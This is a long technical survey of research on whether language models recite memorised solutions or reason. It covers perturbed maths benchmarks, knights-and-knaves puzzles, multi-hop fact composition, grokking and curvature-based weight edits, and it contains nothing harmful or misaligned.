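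Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, built tasks in which stored knowledge doesn't help. In one, a model is given a list of random letter strings, about 128,000 tokens long, and must find five consecutive strings that are in alphabetical order. The models tested, which included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 and have all since been replaced by newer ones, did well on several basic versions but much worse on harder ones. One harder version adds eight decoys, each in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair.

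A model that accepts a decoy may be using a shortcut, judging whether a sequence looks sorted instead of checking each pair. But another result suggests that the amount of checking is also a problem. Most models became much less accurate when asked for *all* the sequences that met a condition instead of any one of them, even though each list contained only one such sequence and the correct answer was the same. Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate. The models could write at most 16,000 tokens, far too few to check the whole list in writing.

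Very long outputs are also a problem, at least for open models that do not reason first. *Staying on Task* (2026) gave seven of them documents of about 65,000 tokens that required about 61,000 tokens of output, and told them not to think before answering. The best, DeepSeek V4 Flash, completed 17% of the documents without an error, and four models completed none. Even a model that got 99.8% of items right would complete only about 13.5% of documents without an error if each document required 1,000 separate items. Such rare errors could come from a shortcut, a limit of attention or ordinary noise, and the completion rate alone does not show which.

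## Do models recite solutions where they should reason?

A model that answers a well-known maths problem correctly may have worked out the answer or recalled a stored solution, and the answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers therefore alter the problem so that the same method still works but the stored answer is wrong. If accuracy drops, the model may have been reciting, but the drop is evidence of this only if the altered problem is no harder than the original. Researchers disagree about whether the best-known test meets that condition.

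### New names and numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied this method to GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school maths problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 new versions of each.

In one original problem, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, bringing the total to 62 toys. Without the balls there are 31 + 8 + 9 = 48 toys, so the tube contained 62 − 48 = 14 balls. The template that Mirzadeh and colleagues made from this problem keeps the wording but changes the names and numbers. A new version could have 40 blocks, 25 animals, 30 rings and 215 toys in total. The same method now gives 215 − 95 = 120 balls, but a model that recited the original solution would still answer 14.

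They also wrote harder versions with extra conditions, and versions with a clause that should not change the answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent for seven of the 25 models they tested.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
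| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated the scores on the original problems. They also hypothesise that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data.

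The harder versions are weak evidence that models recite solutions, because extra steps give any solver more chances to make a mistake. The new names and numbers are a better test, but they made little difference to the strongest models.

### How much of the drop is real?

Many of the drops are small compared with the uncertainty of a 100-question test. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of

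$$\sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{100}} \approx 0.032$$

so the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell by 5.9 points. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov tested each model separately and found that only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Taking the models together, they found weak evidence of an overall drop.

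Even some of the significant results are doubtful, because they may come from copying errors. Gemma 7B, one of the three that did worse, fell from 50% to 25.6%, but the original results list the same 25.6% for its chat version. Llama 3 8B, the model that did better, also has the same score as its chat version.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Accuracy changed significantly for eight models, but not for Gemma 7B.

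The new versions also tend to contain larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template about Sophie's toys cannot produce the original problem, because it requires a total of at least 100 toys and at least 85 bouncy balls. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. This 4.5-point difference is nearly as large as the model's overall drop, though it comes from a single template. When Długosz and colleagues allowed for the size of the numbers, the change was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

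Długosz and colleagues then changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote code and left the arithmetic to a computer, so it had probably struggled with the calculations. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the drop appeared only with the standard examples. Larger numbers did not explain it, and the only explanation the researchers could find was patterns learned in training. They tested no model with more than 30 billion parameters.

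Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under Ivanova's assumptions but reject those assumptions. In their view, a solver that understands a school problem should get practically every version right, so any variation counts against it. They point out that Gemma 2 9B's answers varied even when only the names changed and the arithmetic stayed the same. This shows the model was unreliable, but it is odd evidence for recitation. A recited answer would still be correct after a change of names, unless the new names stopped the model from recognising the problem.

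### What counts as an irrelevant clause?

Adding an irrelevant clause caused much larger drops, which Ivanova and colleagues found significant in all 25 models. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Some models barely improved even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause.

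By the definitions used so far, this error looks more like a shortcut than recitation. School problems rarely include numbers that the solution doesn't need, so a model that uses every number will usually be right. It could do the same with a problem it has never seen.

However, a reader might also reasonably assume the clause is there for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tests this explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post's author had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and approved only 117. In one rejected clause, officials later reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which plausibly changes the score.

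On the full set, the models' accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. On the approved problems, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by at most 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. GPT-4o had lost 32 points in the original study, so progress since 2024 cannot explain the difference, and the choice of clauses must matter.

This check is somewhat circular. A language model decided which clauses were irrelevant, so the approved clauses are probably ones that language models can easily ignore. The result was the same when Claude Opus did the checking and approved 36% of the problems, but Claude Opus is also a language model, so that check has the same problem.

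Some errors in the original study are also hard to defend as reasonable readings. One problem is to find what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. Ambiguity probably explains much of the drop, but not all of it.

### Memorising puzzles while learning to solve them

Researchers can more easily tell whether a model has memorised a problem if they control its training. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

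In one puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says, in effect, that they are the same type. If Oliver were a knave, Jacob would be either a knight making a false statement or a knave making a true one. Both are impossible, so Oliver must be a knight. His statement is therefore true, and Jacob is a knave.

Suppose one word changes, so that Oliver says Jacob is a *knight*. The same reasoning shows that Oliver is a knight, but Jacob is now a knight too. A model that recites the old answer will get Jacob wrong. Xie and colleagues used a program to make such changes and check that each altered puzzle had exactly one solution, different from the original's. They also made changes that did not affect the logic, such as using unusual names.

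They scored memorisation as

$$\text{memorisation score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

where consistency is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 54 of those 90 after the change, its consistency is 60% and its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

A high score does not prove memorisation. A model with a 70% chance of solving any puzzle, familiar or not, would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 without having memorised anything. Comparing scores on training puzzles and new ones is more informative, and the fine-tuned models generally scored higher on the puzzles they had trained on.

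The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a fixed number of characters. They trained some versions on worked solutions and others only on the answers. The models learned to solve nearly all the easier training puzzles. Their memorisation scores reached about 50% on training puzzles with eight characters.

But the models also got better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles with one number of characters generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. After training on only the answers to 10,000 eight-character puzzles, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new ones. Before training it had solved almost none, and a random guess would be right once in 256 times.

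As Llama 3 8B trained on answers, its memorisation score rose, yet a smaller share of its correct answers failed when the puzzles were changed. A made-up example shows how both can happen. Early in training, a model solves 40% of the training puzzles, and 80% of those solutions fail when the puzzles are changed. Its memorisation score is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and it solves 8% of the puzzles consistently. Later, it solves every puzzle, and half of the solutions fail when the puzzles are changed. Its score has risen to 0.50, and the share of puzzles it solves consistently has risen from 8% to 50%.

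Memorisation and reasoning can therefore grow together, without one displacing the other, because both let the model solve puzzles that it previously could not. We cannot predict how well a model will handle new problems just from knowing that it has memorised many training problems.

What the models learned is less clear. Llama 3 8B improved even when every training answer gave at least one character the wrong role. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the roles that were still correct. But they chose the number of wrong roles at random, from one to all, so on average more than half the roles were probably wrong. The model may have improved partly by getting used to the task. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, though it did when at most half were.

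The researchers also fitted probes to Llama 3 8B's activations to separate true statements about a puzzle from false ones. After answer-only training, the best probes were almost perfectly accurate. The researchers tested each probe on the same 400 statements they had used to fit it, which makes high accuracy easier to reach, but accuracy was much lower for the model before fine-tuning. This suggests that the model had learned something about the logic of the puzzles as well as their answers.

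Xie and colleagues leave open whether the models had learned shortcuts that solve only some puzzles. When the rules changed so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, the models got nearly everything wrong. They may have kept assuming that knights tell the truth. The memorisation score counts such failures as memorisation, although that assumption could cause them even if the models had stored no answers.

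### Tracing answers back to the training data

Another approach is to look for the training text behind an answer. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, did this with the Pythia models, whose training data is public. They paired phrases from test questions with related phrases from the answers, then counted how often the two occurred in the same training document:

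$$P(\text{answer phrase} \mid \text{question phrase}) = \frac{\text{count of both together}}{\text{count of the question phrase}}$$

If a question phrase occurs 1,000 times, and the answer phrase appears alongside it in 200 of those cases, the answer phrase's estimated probability is 20%. Wang and colleagues ranked the phrase pairs twice, once by these estimates and once by the probabilities the model gave them. They call the correlation between the two rankings "distributional memorisation", which is a looser sense of memorisation than storing particular items.

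The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. It was weaker for MMLU, which mixes knowledge with reasoning, and not significant for translation. As models grew, the correlation rose only for TriviaQA. This fits the idea that models answer factual questions from matching text but rely more on generalisation for other tasks.

The evidence on maths is weak, because the Pythia models got fewer than 5% of GSM8K problems right. Wang and colleagues also define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so their measure could not show both rising together, as both did on the knights and knaves puzzles.

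In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, that could do the maths they were tested on. They gave each model 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as the value of (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line.

They then estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced each response. Retraining the model without each document was not feasible, so they used an approximation called an influence function:

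$$\text{influence}(x) \approx -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(x)$$

Here $L(x)$ is the training loss on document $x$, $f$ is the log-probability of the response, and $H$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. $-H^{-1}\nabla L(x)$ estimates how the weights would move if the document counted for more in training. Multiplying this by $\nabla f$ gives an estimate of how much that move would raise the log-probability of the response.

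The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. For reasoning questions it almost never did, even when it was somewhere in the 5 million documents.

In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document that influenced a model's answer to one reasoning question also tended to influence its answers to others of the same type. The influential documents often showed a method, such as formulas or code for calculating a slope. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many documents instead of retrieving answers from a few.

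This is better evidence against recitation than a high test score, because a model that recited would depend on documents containing the answer or the steps. But Ruis and colleagues chose types of reasoning problem on which the models were at least 80% accurate, so the results cover only successful reasoning. Models may still recite when a problem is too hard for them or looks like a famous one.

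If models learn from procedures, more practice with procedures should help. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports this with a training experiment. Models that first trained on abstract procedural data benefited more from later training on language, code or maths.

### When contamination looks like progress

Contamination can make a training method appear to improve reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in reinforcement learning research to contaminated tests. If a model memorised the answers to a test during pretraining but seldom produces them, rewarding correct answers could make it produce them more often. Its score would then rise even if it had become no better at solving new problems.

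The gain would then be real on that test but would not carry over to others. To measure reasoning, researchers need problems that cannot have been in the training data, such as freshly generated ones. They also need such problems to compare models, since one model's training data may include more of the test than another's.

### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether models fail at long puzzles because they cannot reason. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025) compared models that write out long reasoning with similar models that do not, using puzzles that could be made larger, for example by adding disks to a stack that the model had to move.

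Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but on hard ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that reasoning models only delay the collapse and have the same fundamental limitations as ordinary ones. One might expect a model that had learned a general procedure to keep applying it to larger puzzles.

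*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote, argues that the original paper's test did not distinguish failures of reasoning from limits on output. It adds that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty.

The disk puzzle, known as the Tower of Hanoi, takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. The same procedure works for any number of disks. A model that used this procedure and got each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the 10-disk puzzle in 36% of attempts, the 12-disk puzzle in under 2%, and the 15-disk puzzle practically never. Rare slips can therefore make accuracy collapse on larger puzzles even when the model uses the right procedure.

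The accuracy of a model without a general procedure would also collapse, so the dispute cannot be settled from these scores alone. The comment recommends accepting other forms of solution, such as a program that generates the moves. This would test whether a model knows a procedure without requiring it to carry out thousands of steps. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could recite the program too. Changing the puzzle's rules would make this a better test of reasoning.

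### Problems with no solution to recite

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in the blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem had been open since the late 1970s, so the models had no known proof to recite. It concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers that looks much like the determinant, which is fairly quick to calculate. The proofs establish that, for ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called the result the year's most important in computational complexity so far.

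This shows that language models can do more than reproduce solutions from their training data. Contamination cannot explain it, since there was no solution to leak. The models could draw on published techniques, but applying a known technique to a new problem is generalisation, and mathematicians do it too. The hypothesis that Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed about the models of 2024 therefore does not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

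The proofs do not show how often a model recites when a stored answer is available, because an open problem has no stored answer. A model could therefore prove a new theorem and still respond to an altered version of a famous puzzle with the stored answer to the original.

Research and everyday use also differ in how much failure they allow. A researcher needs only one successful proof, and a checker can reject the failed attempts. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 5,000 independent attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time. Someone who asks a routine question, such as the car-wash one, usually gets a single answer and has no proof checker.

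## Why do models fail to combine facts they know?

A language model may be able to state that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his wife was Yoko Ono, yet fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" when it has to answer immediately. It must recall Lennon without writing his name, then use that to recall Ono. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning, where each fact is a hop and Lennon is the bridge between them. Models do much better when they can write out the steps, because "Lennon" then becomes part of the context and the second step is ordinary recall.

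These failures appear to fit the balance hypothesis well, because a model that recalls two facts but cannot combine them seems to have memorised without generalising. Researchers can check that the model knows both facts, and the rule for combining them is the same for any pair.

### Right answers without the bridge

A model can also answer correctly without finding the bridge. Suppose someone asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is the year, 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model could skip the year and answer "United States" because Johansson's name often appears near that country's in training text, or because it is a common answer to questions about the Olympics.

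A fair test has to exclude questions whose first and last items may have appeared together in training, and questions a model could answer by guessing a common answer. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, cite a finding by Yang and colleagues that memorised answers explain much, though not all, of models' success on two-hop questions. Searching a whole pretraining dataset for such answers is very hard, so many researchers use invented facts instead.

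### Combining facts after long training

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small eight-layer transformer on 40,000 atomic facts, 20 about each of 2,000 invented entities, and on many combinations of those facts. For example, "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" combine into "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The researchers kept 5% of the atomic facts out of every combination, so the model saw those facts only on their own.

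The model fitted its training data almost perfectly after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right, even when it had seen both facts in other combinations. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of these right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and small transformers also show it on division problems.

Wang and colleagues explain grokking, the change from memorising combinations to working them out, by how much each solution has to store. In one of their set-ups, the training data contained 40,000 atomic facts and about 273,600 combinations of them. A model that memorised everything separately would store about 313,600 facts, while one that worked out the combinations would need at most two copies of each atomic fact, or 80,000. Weight decay favours the solution that stores less, and the researchers confirmed that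 stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner. More combinations per atomic fact also sped it up, but more data in the same proportions did not.

Up to this point, the results fit the balance hypothesis, since the model first memorised the combinations and then learned a rule that replaced most of that memory. But after 2 million steps, the model's accuracy was still zero on combinations of facts that had appeared only on their own.

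### Where the network stores each fact

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced some of the network's activations with activations from a slightly different prompt and checked whether the answer changed. They found that the lower layers looked up the first fact and had identified the bridge by layer 5. The upper layers then used the bridge to look up the second fact.

To combine two facts, a model uses the first to find the bridge, the entity that links them, and then looks up the second. Information passes through the layers in one direction, so the upper layers need their own copy of the second fact. Training stores a copy there only if that fact has come second in some combination. Other facts are stored only in the lower layers, which the model cannot return to after finding the bridge.

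The same kind of network did much better at comparing two people's ages. It looked up both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compared them in the upper ones. After grokking, it could compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison. A transformer can therefore apply a rule to facts that appeared only on their own in training, as long as it doesn't have to look up one fact after another.

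In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fact's position in the question matters. They also built a looped network, which passes information through the same four layers twice, so a fact stored once is available for both lookups. The table compares the two designs on new combinations.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
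|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in combinations | Seen in combinations | Near-perfect | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Seen in combinations | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Seen in combinations | Seen only alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | Near chance | 84% |

For the ordinary network to combine two facts, the second had to have appeared in combinations during training but the first did not, as Wang and colleagues' explanation predicts. The looped design also worked on real facts written in ordinary language, though less well. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy was 79% if the first had appeared in combinations and 66% if it had not.

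This intervention is good evidence that the failure in small networks comes from how they store and retrieve facts, not from a wrong balance between memorisation and generalisation. The ordinary network had memorised the atomic facts and learned to combine facts, but it could not retrieve some of them when it needed them. Too little generalisation would not explain why the same kind of network succeeded at comparisons.

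Sharing weights between layers makes it possible for a network to use a fact as either the first or second hop, but the network may still have to learn to do so. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught 2,000 new facts to networks that shared weights in this way and had already learned to combine facts. The networks could quickly use a new fact as the first hop, but when a new fact came second, they often found the bridge and still failed to answer. To answer, they needed either much longer training or many more examples that combined the new facts.

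### Teaching new facts to language models

Balesni and colleagues ran a similar test on larger, pretrained models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included two-hop questions and answers about 450 such pairs of facts. They then asked two-hop questions about 243 other pairs, whose facts the models had learned only separately.

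All four models recalled the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues found three conditions in which models could combine facts without writing out the steps:

- **Both facts were in the same training document.** Llama then answered some questions correctly. But seeing "Russ" and "Showing" together may have taught it to link them directly, without using Hay.
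- **Both facts were in the prompt.** Llama could answer some questions even when the prompt also contained ten unrelated pairs of facts, and without any fine-tuning.
- **The second fact came from pretraining.** The researchers taught Llama the favourite programming languages of invented people, then asked about those languages, for example who created them. Across 17 sets of such facts, Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions.

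The last result cannot come from a link between the first and last items, because the people did not exist before the experiment. Balesni and colleagues found the result surprising and did not explain it, but it matches the second row of the table above: the new fact came first, and the old fact may well have come second in some combination in the pretraining data. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the new fact second. If the explanation is right, the model should then fail to combine the two facts.

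Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they stored the facts in the wrong order across their layers. If the models stored facts in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by luck, and the models should have answered about half of the questions correctly, but they scored at chance. The researchers then trained the first fact of each pair into Llama's lower layers and the second into higher ones, and the model still failed. This training also made Llama worse at recalling single facts, which weakens the test, but the result suggests that storing facts in the right order is not enough.

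Researchers suspect a mismatch in how the network represents the bridge, the name that links the two facts. Llama learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns who Russ's wife is, but it learns to respond to "Hay" as an input when it learns where Hay was born. The two internal forms may differ too much for one to serve as the other. Having the model write the name down solves this, because the output then becomes an input.

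In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested whether the right pretraining text could prevent the failure. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. In a typical result, a model correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Models with 124 million to 774 million parameters did equally badly.

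The researchers then added statements that combined facts about some of the people. Accuracy on two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76%, but never exceeded 2% for the others. The statements helped only if some of them left out the friend's name, as the questions did.

The model may have reached 76% without learning to combine facts. The added statements may have contained the answers, in which case the model could have recalled them. Karmim and colleagues also suspect that it learned links about particular people rather than a reusable rule. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2% for everyone, which supports this explanation.

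### Facts that work in one direction

A model can fail to generalise even a single fact. The post *Which relations can be generalized implicitly* gives the example of a model that was trained on the sentence "Abyssal Melodies was composed by Uriah Hawthorne" but could not infer that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023, and researchers call it the reversal curse.

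"X was composed by Y" always implies "Y composed X". But next-token training on the first sentence teaches a model to produce the composer's name after the title, and never the title after the composer's name. The model stores the fact as a link in one direction instead of as a relation between two things. It could know the general rule and still fail to name the piece when given the composer, because the composer's name would not lead it to retrieve the title.

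According to Balesni and colleagues, researchers have observed the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text and on large synthetic datasets, as well as in fine-tuned models. It also affects two-hop questions. A model that sees both facts in one document can learn to link Russ to Showing only if "Showing" comes after "Russ".

Facts in the context should be easier to combine, because the network can attend to both names at once and does not have to retrieve either from its weights. This may be why Llama could combine facts in its prompt but not facts it had learned separately through fine-tuning.

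Models can struggle to combine facts even when all of them are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on 1–2 trillion tokens of text. The prompts gave three people's birth years and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, for example that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The models had to complete a sentence giving Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter transformers were right about 50% of the time, but they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. No other model reliably beat guessing.

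This task required no stored facts, so where the models store facts cannot explain the failure. They apparently had not learned to use the result of one lookup to start another. Allen-Zhu tested them before any fine-tuning, and larger models may learn the skill.

### Can larger models do it?

Wang and colleagues point out that, in earlier studies, models did not get better at combining known facts as they grew. More recent models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) wrote questions about real but mostly unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

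GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-hop questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated its scores. The results also depend on which facts the questions use, as Opus 4's two-hop score rose to 52% with better-known facts.

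Another of Greenblatt's experiments suggests that large models are also better at looking up facts side by side than one after another. When asked for the sum of the atomic number of uranium (92) and the age at which Euler died (76), Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 168 in all 128 attempts. When asked which element's atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead, 82), it was wrong every time. Across many such questions, Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of the sums right but only 7.3% of the elements. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% and 36.0%.

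Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their small network. The model can look up both numbers at the same time, but it has to finish the sum before it can look up the element. However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the layers of large models handle the hops in sequence.

Where large models store facts is probably not the only limit on their ability to combine them. When Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 17% to 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34%. The numbers contain no information about the answer and do not change where the model stores its facts, but they give it more tokens over which to compute before it answers. Some of the original failures therefore probably came from too little computation.

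## Can memory and reasoning be told apart inside the network?

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' answers, which rarely show how a model reached them. If recall and reasoning relied on different parts of the network, researchers could see which part produced an error, or disable one part and see which errors disappeared. They have looked for such a division in the weights, the activations and individual neurons. Reciting text is partly separable from more general abilities, but the results for arithmetic differ by method, with one grouping it close to memory and another with reasoning.

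### Weights that few examples use

Training leaves a model's weights at a point where the loss is low. Moving the weights from there raises the loss sharply in some directions and barely in others. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises, so a small step of size $\epsilon$ in a direction with curvature $c$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}c\epsilon^2$.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2024), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, used the curvature of the loss around a single training example to measure how strongly a network had memorised it. Curvature tends to be high around an exactly memorised example because a small change can sharply increase the loss. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, averaged the curvature over many examples instead and found that memorisation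 was associated with low curvature.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. One direction in the weights supports the memory of a single example, with a curvature of 100 for that example and 0 for the other 999. Another direction supports grammar, with a curvature of 1 for every example. The average is 0.1 for the memory and 1 for the grammar, so the memory looks flatter even though it is far sharper for the one example that needs it. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, put this in general form. The average curvature is

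$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} F_x$$

where $F_x$ is the contribution of example $x$ and $N$ is the number of examples. Contributions along a shared direction add up, while dividing by $N$ nearly wipes out a direction that only one example uses.

A full table of curvatures for a model with 7 billion weights would have about 49 quintillion entries, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$ that they studied, they ran about 20 million tokens of text through the model. They recorded the activations $a$ going into the matrix and the gradients $g$ coming back to its output. The curvature is then approximately

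$$F_W \approx G \otimes A, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[gg^\top], \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of $G$ by every entry of $A$. The edit has three steps:

- **Find the main directions.** Let $u_i$ be the directions in which the gradients vary (the eigenvectors of $G$), with strengths $\lambda_i$, and let $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ be the same for the activations.
- **Split the matrix into components.** Each pair of directions gives one component, $C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$ with $C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$, and its curvature is $\lambda_i\mu_j$.
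- **Delete the flat ones.** Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero.

If the strengths are 3 and 1 for the gradients and 2 and 1 for the activations, the four components have curvatures of 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 12. To preserve at least 60% of the total, or 7.2, the edit keeps the components with curvatures of 6 and 3 and deletes the other two.

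### What is left of each ability

Merullo and colleagues applied this edit to OLMo-2 7B, an open model, keeping 60% of the curvature in two matrices in each of layers 23 to 25. The unedited model recited nearly all the passages in their test sets. After the edit, it recited 3.4% of the passages from its training data and 16.1% of a set of historical quotations. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the edited model kept on each kind of task.

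| Task | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Facts from stored knowledge | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting text | 3–16% |

In one of the maths problems, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model could still plan the solution. It wrote the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 sheep in Charleston and 160 in Toulouse, but then it added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

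Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. It fell by 78% for naming a company's chief executive but barely changed for naming a country's largest city. This makes sense if curvature reflects how many training examples use a direction. A very common fact helps to predict many passages, so the weights that support it can have much the same curvature as those that support a rule.

The percentages in the table do not allow for guessing, so they make some tasks look more robust than they are. A model that guesses on a true-or-false test scores 50%. A model whose score fell from 60% to 57% would keep 95% of its accuracy but lose 30% of its advantage over guessing. One example of improved reasoning that Merullo and colleagues give is also less impressive than it looks. The edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as false, where the original had answered true.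 But both models wrongly evaluated "False or not (True)" as true along the way.

It is also unclear how much of the effect on recitation depends on curvature. Merullo and colleagues tried a simpler edit that deletes the smallest components of each weight matrix without measuring curvature. It worked about as well on the 7B model, which still recited 3.0% of the training passages and 17.5% of the quotations. On a 1B version, the curvature edit did better on the quotations, leaving 27.7% compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit. Both edits also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

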